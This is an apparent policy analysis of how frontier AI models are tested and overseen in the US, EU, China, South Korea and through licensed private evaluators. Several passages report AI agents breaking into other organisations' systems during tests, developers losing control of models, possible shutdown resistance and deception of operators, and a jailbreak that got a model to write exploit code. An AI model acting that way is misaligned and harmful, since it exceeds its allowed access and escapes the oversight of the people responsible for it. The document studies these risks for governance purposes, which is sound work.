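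In a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's plan, Khan argues that the evaluation is closer to advisory than mandatory, since a developer that disagrees with CAISI can release the model anyway and face only embarrassment beforehand and perhaps liability afterwards. Khan thinks that combination is workable for most risks and weakest for catastrophes. Khan also objects that the deadline rule binds developers least when CAISI has the least capacity, and suggests either funding that keeps pace with the number of evaluations or a time-limited extension in place of automatic release. The Gottheimer bill later proposed a similar extension, but the developer could still release the model once the extended period ended. Khan grants that the plan's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

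Anthropic took a different position eight days after OpenAI. Its *Advanced AI Framework* proposed that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government (Anthropic, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), the independent tests would be mandatory for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, and the government could block or delay a dangerous release. Anthropic's support for this power suggests that a blocked release would not ruin a frontier developer. But a company can support the power in general and still fight its use against one of its own models.

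The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would place testing under the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that participation would be mandatory for developers above a computing threshold. The bill's text, available on Congress.wiki, gives the department 90 days to set up the programme and forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying. Compliance seems to mean taking part and handing over information, so a developer could comply even if its model did badly in the tests.

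The bill fines violators at least $1 million a day. At the minimum rate, a company that sold M throughout a 30-day review would pay $30 million, a tenth of the hypothetical cost of waiting. A court could impose more, but a developer that expected the minimum would save money by ignoring the law. A penalty tied to the model's revenue would be harder to treat as a business expense.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released six principles on 7 October 2026. She wants NIST to set standards for frontier models, government and third parties to test the models continuously, and independent auditors to confirm compliance, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A committee aide suggested that people with national security expertise might test whether models could help someone build nuclear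 or biological weapons, while third parties might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Continuous testing would catch problems that appear when a developer adds new tools after release. The principles are not a bill, and the aide said enforcement was still to be worked out, so it is unclear whether a bad result would keep a model off the market.

The proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The pause avoids the objection that tests are immature, because developers would wait while the agency was set up. But the pause has no fixed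 end, and at a cost of $10 million a day, even preventing the trillion-dollar harm would not justify delaying a single model indefinitely.

The ban's scope would depend heavily on how the bill defines superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Agents had already entered secured systems without authorisation in the summer of 2026. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover models that were already on the market when the sponsors introduced the bill, but if a model had to meet them all, the ban might cover nothing for some time.

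The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to press for legislation on frontier models and sees interest in both parties. But it considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

### China's filing system

China already requires some AI services to pass a review before public release. Its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply this requirement to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization", which would likely include a chatbot that millions of people can ask about the news. Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that providers of such services must carry out a security assessment and file with algorithm and model registries managed by the Cyberspace Administration of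 China.

The Chinese rules apply to services that could influence the public, so they cover different systems from the American bills. The provider of a small model that writes persuasive political posts could have to file even if the model was useless to a hacker. An American threshold based on computing power would exempt that model and cover a very large one that writes only software. Carvao describes the Chinese system as closely tied to information control and content restrictions. A provider can therefore pass by making sure its chatbot avoids forbidden subjects, which would not show whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen.

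Still, Chinese developers have kept releasing capable models under this system, which suggests that review before release need not cripple an industry. AISI found two of these models only four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The comparison is rough, because publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is different from opening a chatbot to the Chinese public, and nobody knows how fast the same companies would have moved without the rules.

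The larger worry for democracies is that a safety review can turn into control over speech or over which companies succeed. Carvao thinks review becomes risky without statutory limits, clear standards, deadlines, a right of appeal and protection from political interference, and recommends limiting it to a narrow class of dangerous capabilities. Speed is a separate concern. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, wanted reviews to take days or a few weeks, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that oversight could make innovation move "at the speed of Washington". The deadline in the Gottheimer bill partly addresses both men's concerns, but it does not prevent an official from making a politically motivated decision on time.

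### How the United States suspended Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to stop the sale of a frontier model, without any law on pre-release review. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so the restriction on foreigners shut out Americans as well.

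The letter gave two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, under which the Commerce Department can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

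Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export controls, thought both grounds looked stretched. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Fable's customers used the model this way, and a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, whereas the letter covered all foreigners. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

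The evidence behind the letter is also in dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It says that Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but if it is right, the government took a model away from every customer for nearly three weeks over something that people could do with much weaker models. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI was responsible for assessment. He also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did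 not need one.

Anthropic got the models back on the market by making changes and promises. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. In a letter that Ghaffary and Eastland describe, Lutnick said the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. In practice, Anthropic needed the government's consent to return Fable to the market, although no statute required that consent and no published standard set out how to obtain it.

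There was no shared measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low for added capability. A government reviewer with the power to block a model would need a scale like this in advance. Otherwise it could refuse any model, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make one that nobody can jailbreak.

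The episode gives supporters of a statute a good argument. The government will sometimes stop a model whatever the law says about licensing, so developers could be better off with a review that has published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal than with a private letter. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and that this action did not meet that standard. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly warns that one-off private directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the episode as part of a wider shift towards ad hoc control, and notes that a week before the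 letter, the administration had told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

That directive also supports the case against giving the government a stronger power. The government is a customer of the companies it would be reviewing, and in 2026 it was in open conflict with one of them, Anthropic. Some observers speculated that officials had singled the company out because of that conflict. Nobody has shown that they did, but a developer would have found it hard to prove or disprove from a private letter. A statute could require written reasons and let a court examine them. It would also give officials a routine opportunity to delay every new model, whereas the export letter was an unusual step that exposed them to a lawsuit.

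The effect spread beyond Anthropic to OpenAI, which at the government's request first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that officials had approved. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, Gold reports, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA. Less than a month earlier, the company's own blueprint had left release decisions to developers. Kessler told the committee that companies that avoid the executive order's voluntary route now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models, according to S&P Global. A developer deciding whether to volunteer has to weigh that warning without knowing what would prompt another letter.

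## The case for testing by developers under a regulator that can intervene

In the European Union, a company that builds a frontier model has to test it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can check the company's work. The company doesn't need official consent to release the model there. But if its tests were poor, or its account of them was false, the Commission can fine it and order it to withdraw the model.

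Supporters of this arrangement point out that the developer knows the model best. The engineers who trained it know what data they used, which filters failed during development and what the model did when staff first tried it on real work. They can test it every week during training, whereas a government institute might see it once, shortly before release. The company that expects to profit from the model also pays to find out whether it is dangerous, so taxpayers fund only the regulator's checks.

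The drawback of testing by developers is that a company wants its own product to do well. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, sees a risk that fierce competition will lead companies to sell products they have not tested enough, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The regulator's task is to make selling such products unprofitable. For most breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

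Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could save €300 million by skipping a month of tests. Its maximum fine is €600 million, so the fine alone would deter it only if the chance of being caught and fined in full were above 50 per cent. If the Commission also took its model off the market for 60 days, costing the developer €10 million a day, the total penalty would be €1.2 billion and any chance above 25 per cent would be enough. The European approach therefore depends on how often the regulator would detect skipped tests.

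### The duties on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models such as M and another for AI products with certain sensitive uses. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

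The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. With half as many tokens, it comes to 6 × 10^24, and the presumption does not apply. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is exceptionally harmless. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter group if it considers the model dangerous.

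The evaluations have to cover more than the cyber capabilities in the US executive order. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act gives little detail on how to test for any of these, beyond calling for up-to-date methods and adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.

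The details are in the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Signatories write two main documents. The safety and security framework sets out in advance how the company will measure risks, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. The model report applies the framework to one model and explains why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.

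If the developer learns on 1 March that M will cross the computing threshold, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps while M is still being trained. If it has no framework yet, it must complete one within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The model report is due by the day M goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later.

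The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may therefore first read the full case for M's safety three weeks after the public gets M. Nobody has to wait for the regulator, as they would under prior approval. But the developer decides how much risk is too much, and if it is wrong, the office finds out at the same time as the users or later.

### What the AI Office can order

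According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if the talks do not settle its concerns. A company that refuses access or ignores an order risks the same 3 per cent fine.

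The office can evaluate a model only if the documents it has received are insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand new safeguards against such a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure, including how developers must give access, how the Commission picks outside experts and how a company can answer preliminary findings. Anthropic had no comparable procedure to rely on when the US government restricted its models in June.

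### High-risk systems

The Act's other main set of rules concerns "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts. Others are for sensitive uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. M itself would not fall under that list, but a program that used M to rank job applicants would.

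The maker of that program would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the program is accurate enough for its purpose. It would then carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. For hiring software, the maker does this alone, and nobody outside the company has to test the program before sale. The maker reviews its own documents and quality controls, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark that European products carry, and registers the program in an EU database.

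Only some high-risk AI systems must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to assess products. A biometric system needs this assessment unless its maker has fully applied official European standards. AI in a regulated product needs it if the law for that product requires outside assessment, as the law on medical devices often does. Notified bodies have a mixed record. Systems for policing and migration are registered in a section of the register that the public cannot see.

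None of these duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that makers were supposed to follow. In December 2026, an employer can still buy hiring software that no one has assessed under the Act, even though the model inside it may be subject to the rules for general-purpose models.

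### How the EU divides the work

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it delegates to the AI Office. According to *Recital 162*, the aim is to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and 27 national teams would compete to hire them. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are legal, handle most other AI systems.

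If a Dutch company sold hiring software built on M and the software turned out to reject older applicants, the Dutch authority would investigate the software. If it suspected that M was at fault, it could ask the Commission to use its powers against M's developer. If M's developer also sold the hiring software, the AI Office would investigate both the software and M, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The national authorities and the AI Office also share enforcement of a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

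Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* still said that enforcement would depend on member states properly designating these authorities and giving them enough resources, which suggests that some had not finished. The gap matters less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises, than it will for high-risk systems from December 2027.

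A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises both levels. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can issue an alert if a simple majority thinks a model is dangerous. The alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request changes. Alerts can thus come from people who do not work for the developer or the Commission, although they mostly depend on others for access to the models. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

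Each member state must also set up a regulatory sandbox, or share one with other states. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a product under an authority's supervision and according to an agreed plan. If it follows the plan in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaches of the Act, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms. This helps a small firm that is unsure what the law requires. It does much less to control a frontier developer, since nobody has to enter a sandbox. (The same word also means the sealed computer environment in which a developer tests an agent.)

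### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 others received questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered model security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models on the market. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation.

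Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. A legal duty for companies that sell in Europe can therefore, at least formally, cover companies that have no known agreement with the voluntary institutes.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient (Euronews, cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Supporters of mandatory powers can cite this as a case where voluntary cooperation did not produce enough information, though those who favour voluntary institutes can answer that the companies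 were dealing with a body that could fine them, and might have told AISI more.

The companies answered the August requests. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed. Formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December, according to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), which repeats a news agency report based on unnamed sources. By 4 December the Commission seems not to have announced a fine, a direct evaluation or a restriction on any frontier model.

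The models had stayed on sale for more than three months after the first requests, whereas the US government had restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. The slower European procedure gives a company a chance to answer before it loses its market, but it would be poorly suited to a model that was already helping attackers. The threat of a fine is at least believable. The Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different digital law in July, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

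### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also leaves testing to developers. Its safety duties apply to models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and that meet some further criteria. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the developer to stop or correct it.

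The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine would not deter a company that could save hundreds of millions by skipping tests. The ministry has to rely on its power to stop a violation and on companies' concern for their reputation in Korea, so the law is closer to compulsory reporting than to the European arrangement.

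### Whether the regulator can find what the developer missed

An official can learn a good deal from developers' reports without testing a model. Suppose ten companies describe the sealed environments in which they test agents. Nine block every outgoing connection, and the tenth lets agents download software from the internet. An official who compared the reports would spot this weakness, which the tenth company's own staff might have thought normal.

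Problems that the developer does not know about are much harder to find. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked the full picture. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by going back through old test runs, so any earlier report could have been honest and still wrong. The Code of Practice gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the five days begin when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

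The Commission has some sources of information besides the developers. It has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models. Outside evaluators can also find what a developer overlooked. Virkkunen describes using them as an obligation under the Act, but the Act's article on evaluations does not mention outsiders. The Code of Practice sets out this duty, with exceptions, so a company that has not signed the code might dispute that the duty applies to it.

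The AI Office can test the model itself, which is the best reply to doubts about relying on developers' reports. It could give M a long task in an environment with a deliberate security gap and record whether M exploited it, even if M's developer had never thought of the experiment. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to depend on companies' statements.

Direct testing also makes it riskier for developers to submit false reports. If a model report contains 50 claims, ten of them false, and the AI Office repeats the tests behind five claims chosen at random, it has about a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, the chance is 10 per cent. Spot checks would therefore usually catch a developer that lies often but miss a single mistake. They cannot catch a danger that the report never mentions, so the office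 would also need to run its own experiments. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office as too short of staff for its task.

There is also a dispute about when the power to evaluate begins. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers have argued that this exemption puts tests like those in which the agents broke into other companies' systems outside the AI Office's reach. However, the Act also requires developers to address systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as its sale, and under the Commission's guidelines a model's lifecycle starts with its main training run.

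The Commission's position looks stronger for a model that was already on sale in Europe when the incident happened, which may be one reason it asked which models were involved. The lawyers seem more likely to be right about a model that had never left the company. If they are, the EU's powers begin only at release, and a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months without breaking the Act.

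Testing M in Brussels would not reveal a badly sealed environment in San Francisco either. The failures of summer 2026 came partly from the companies' own security, and the Act gives the AI Office no right to search the premises of a general-purpose model developer. Hungary has proposed placing mandatory independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. They could watch the tests as they happened and check the logs the same day. But the EU has few frontier laboratories, so most of these evaluators would work in American offices. The EU could insist on their presence only by threatening to close its market.

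## The case for licensed private evaluators

A government that cannot hire enough testers could license private firms to do the testing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, develop this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what result it wanted, license several private regulators, and require each developer to buy services from one of them. According to an earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), these regulators could be companies or non-profits, and they would need a licence in every jurisdiction where they worked. They would compete for developers' business, but all would have to meet the same public goal.

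Suppose the government decides that no more than one in 10,000 attempts to get nerve-agent instructions out of an AI model may succeed. One evaluator hires 40 chemists to attack the model for a month and charges $5 million. Another builds an AI system that makes a million attempts in a weekend and charges $1 million. If the government accepts both methods as reliable, the model's developer will choose the second, and the first evaluator must find a cheaper method or lose business. If officials had instead required the first method by regulation, they would have to amend the regulation before anybody could use the second.

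Supporters also expect private firms to attract specialists whom the civil service cannot afford. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more governance work. Nobody yet knows how best to organise such teams, and the proposal relies on private bodies competing to find out.

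The argument is strongest where the government can measure the result. It could check the nerve-agent figure by repeating the attack. It would struggle to check whether an evaluator prevents catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a disaster later results from 1 per cent of the models that a careful evaluator approves, and from 3 per cent of those that a lenient one approves. After each has approved 30 models, the careful evaluator has a 74 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lenient one still has a 40 per cent chance. The government might well renew both licences, and developers would prefer the lenient evaluator if it was cheaper. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

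### How an assessment would work

The federal bill closest to this model is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed evaluators, praises the bill for leaving evaluators free to improve their methods.

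The bill's main assessment applies to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. If M's developer is one of them, it must hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The developer chooses the evaluator and presumably pays it. To get a licence, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and a senior Commerce official must find its proposed tests and methods adequate.

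The evaluator can then ask for unredacted records, talk to staff and examine the developer's systems. The developer may set reasonable confidentiality rules to protect its trade secrets, but the evaluator must report any important limit on what it could see. The Commerce Department would therefore likely find out if a developer withheld its test logs.

The evaluator has to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for M's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Red-teamers may be able to estimate the chance that M helps someone make a weapon, but they have no special knowledge of how much M will do for medicine or the economy. So two evaluators could agree on every test result and still reach opposite verdicts. The bill therefore leaves private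 firms to make part of a decision that Hadfield and Clark gave to the government.

The evaluator reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get a finding softened before officials read it. A senior member of the evaluator's staff must certify that the report omits nothing important and that the evaluator has no conflict of interest.

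This timetable is not tied to model releases. If the evaluator reports in January and July, M could go on sale in March before any report has discussed it. The assessments do cover internal deployment, so an evaluator might examine M earlier if the developer's staff were already using it. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service.

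The Commerce Department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if the firm lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. It would also have to revoke the licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. This exception rewards candour, but it also encourages evaluators to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it harder for officials to identify the important ones.

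### What Illinois and California have enacted

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year.

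Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework covering the required topics and has followed it. A developer could therefore pass by following a weak framework, whereas an evaluator under the federal bill would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough.

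The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the act does not mention testing the model or interviewing staff, and the developer can forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy, so they may be unable to tell whether the redactions protect trade secrets or hide embarrassing information.

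Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company that the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Developers may worry more about the published audit than the fine, because customers and courts can read the audit.

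California approved two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate evaluators but do not require frontier developers to hire them. The first, SB 813, creates an official designation for evaluators with proven expertise. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. A designated evaluator may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses. The agency must also write suspension procedures that consider conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

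Fathom was the source of the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), and the bill was weakened considerably before it became law. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early draft, a court hearing an injury lawsuit would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case, so developers have less reason to volunteer for one. But the early draft would have let a company gain protection from lawsuits by paying an evaluator of its own choice, and an injured person would have had to overcome that evaluator's opinion in court.

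The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They register by describing their own methods and qualifications rather than by passing an examination, and the state must announce that it does not endorse them. Anybody can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove an offender after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

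AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing systems that they helped to build. It also bars people from an audit if they worked on its subject for the client during the previous year. Lawmakers weakened the rule against auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version banned this for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bans it only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating for a job with the client days later.

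The register could also be expensive for small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A university team or a small non-profit might not be able to afford that, which would leave the firms with the most paying clients.

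### What the companies have offered

Under Anthropic's June 2026 framework, an evaluator would write and publish its own review of the developer's risk report. It could not reveal trade secrets, but it could otherwise dispute the developer's conclusions and complain about how the developer had treated it. This right would give the evaluator some protection if the developer tried to suppress its findings. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer publishes the evaluator's report and initially decides what to redact.

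Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a catastrophe listed in the bill. The department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

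The judge could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Suppose M's agents were likely to do $300 million of damage to company networks over the next month. The evaluator could publish a harsh review, but M would stay on sale unless its developer chose to withdraw it. If these limits also applied to export controls, the Commerce Department could not have restricted Fable 5 by private letter in June. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in these limits, though they would also protect its rivals.

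The White House accord of September 2026 leaves more discretion to the six companies that agreed to hire external auditors. A voluntary accord cannot create a licence, and no public body could use it to bar an auditor that did poor work, but companies could still replace an auditor they disliked.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to embed outside evaluators in their companies, according to the news agency ANI. Like the evaluators in Hungary's proposal, they could spot a problem during a test, long before an annual auditor would. But evaluators who work beside engineers every day may come to share their view of which problems matter. And since no law requires the arrangement, a company can end it.

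### When the client pays

The main objection to private evaluators is that they depend on developers for business. Suppose an evaluator expects $50 million in future profit, including $20 million from one developer, and finds a serious fault in that developer's model. If it reports the fault, the developer moves to a rival and the evaluator loses the $20 million. If it stays silent and somebody later finds out, it loses its licence and the whole $50 million. An evaluator that cared only about money would report the fault if the chance of discovery were above 40 per cent. Most evaluators probably care about more than money, but strict firms would still lose clients to lenient ones.

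The Illinois act and SB 813 both bar fees that depend on results, but that does not solve the problem, because M's developer could pay this year's fee in full and hire a different evaluator next year.

Random assignment deals with the problem more directly, because if the developer cannot choose its evaluator, a harsh report no longer costs the evaluator $20 million. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on qualities such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. But this would remove much of the market that Hadfield and Clark wanted, because evaluators would compete for good ratings from officials and have less reason to be quick or cheap. For catastrophic risks that trade-off seems worthwhile, since a developer choosing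 its own evaluator has little reason to look for the strictest one.

Anthropic also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. This would help mainly if someone other than the developers chose the evaluators, because strict evaluators would otherwise still lose work. Federally funded research centres, which the Federation of American Scientists recommends as assessors, avoid this problem because the government pays them.

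Under compulsory rotation, an evaluator might have to stop working for a developer after three years. In its last year, it would have no future fees from that client to protect. However, each new evaluator would need time to learn how the developer's systems worked, and might miss faults that an experienced one would catch. Illinois sets no limit on how often a developer can rehire the same auditor.

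A government could also make evaluators liable for careless or dishonest assessments. If the evaluator in the example faced $100 million in damages as well as the loss of its licence, it would be better off reporting the fault whenever the chance of discovery was above about 13 per cent. But a small firm could not pay for a disaster that cost billions, and a firm that had to insure against one might refuse the work.

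Government re-testing makes hidden faults more likely to be discovered. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that M's fault comes to light by itself. If officials also repeat a quarter of all assessments and reliably find what the evaluator hid, the chance of discovery rises to 40 per cent, the point at which the evaluator no longer gains by hiding the fault. This takes far fewer officials than testing every model, but they need the same skills and access as the evaluators they check. Anthropic thinks a government testing body could eventually replace the private evaluators altogether.

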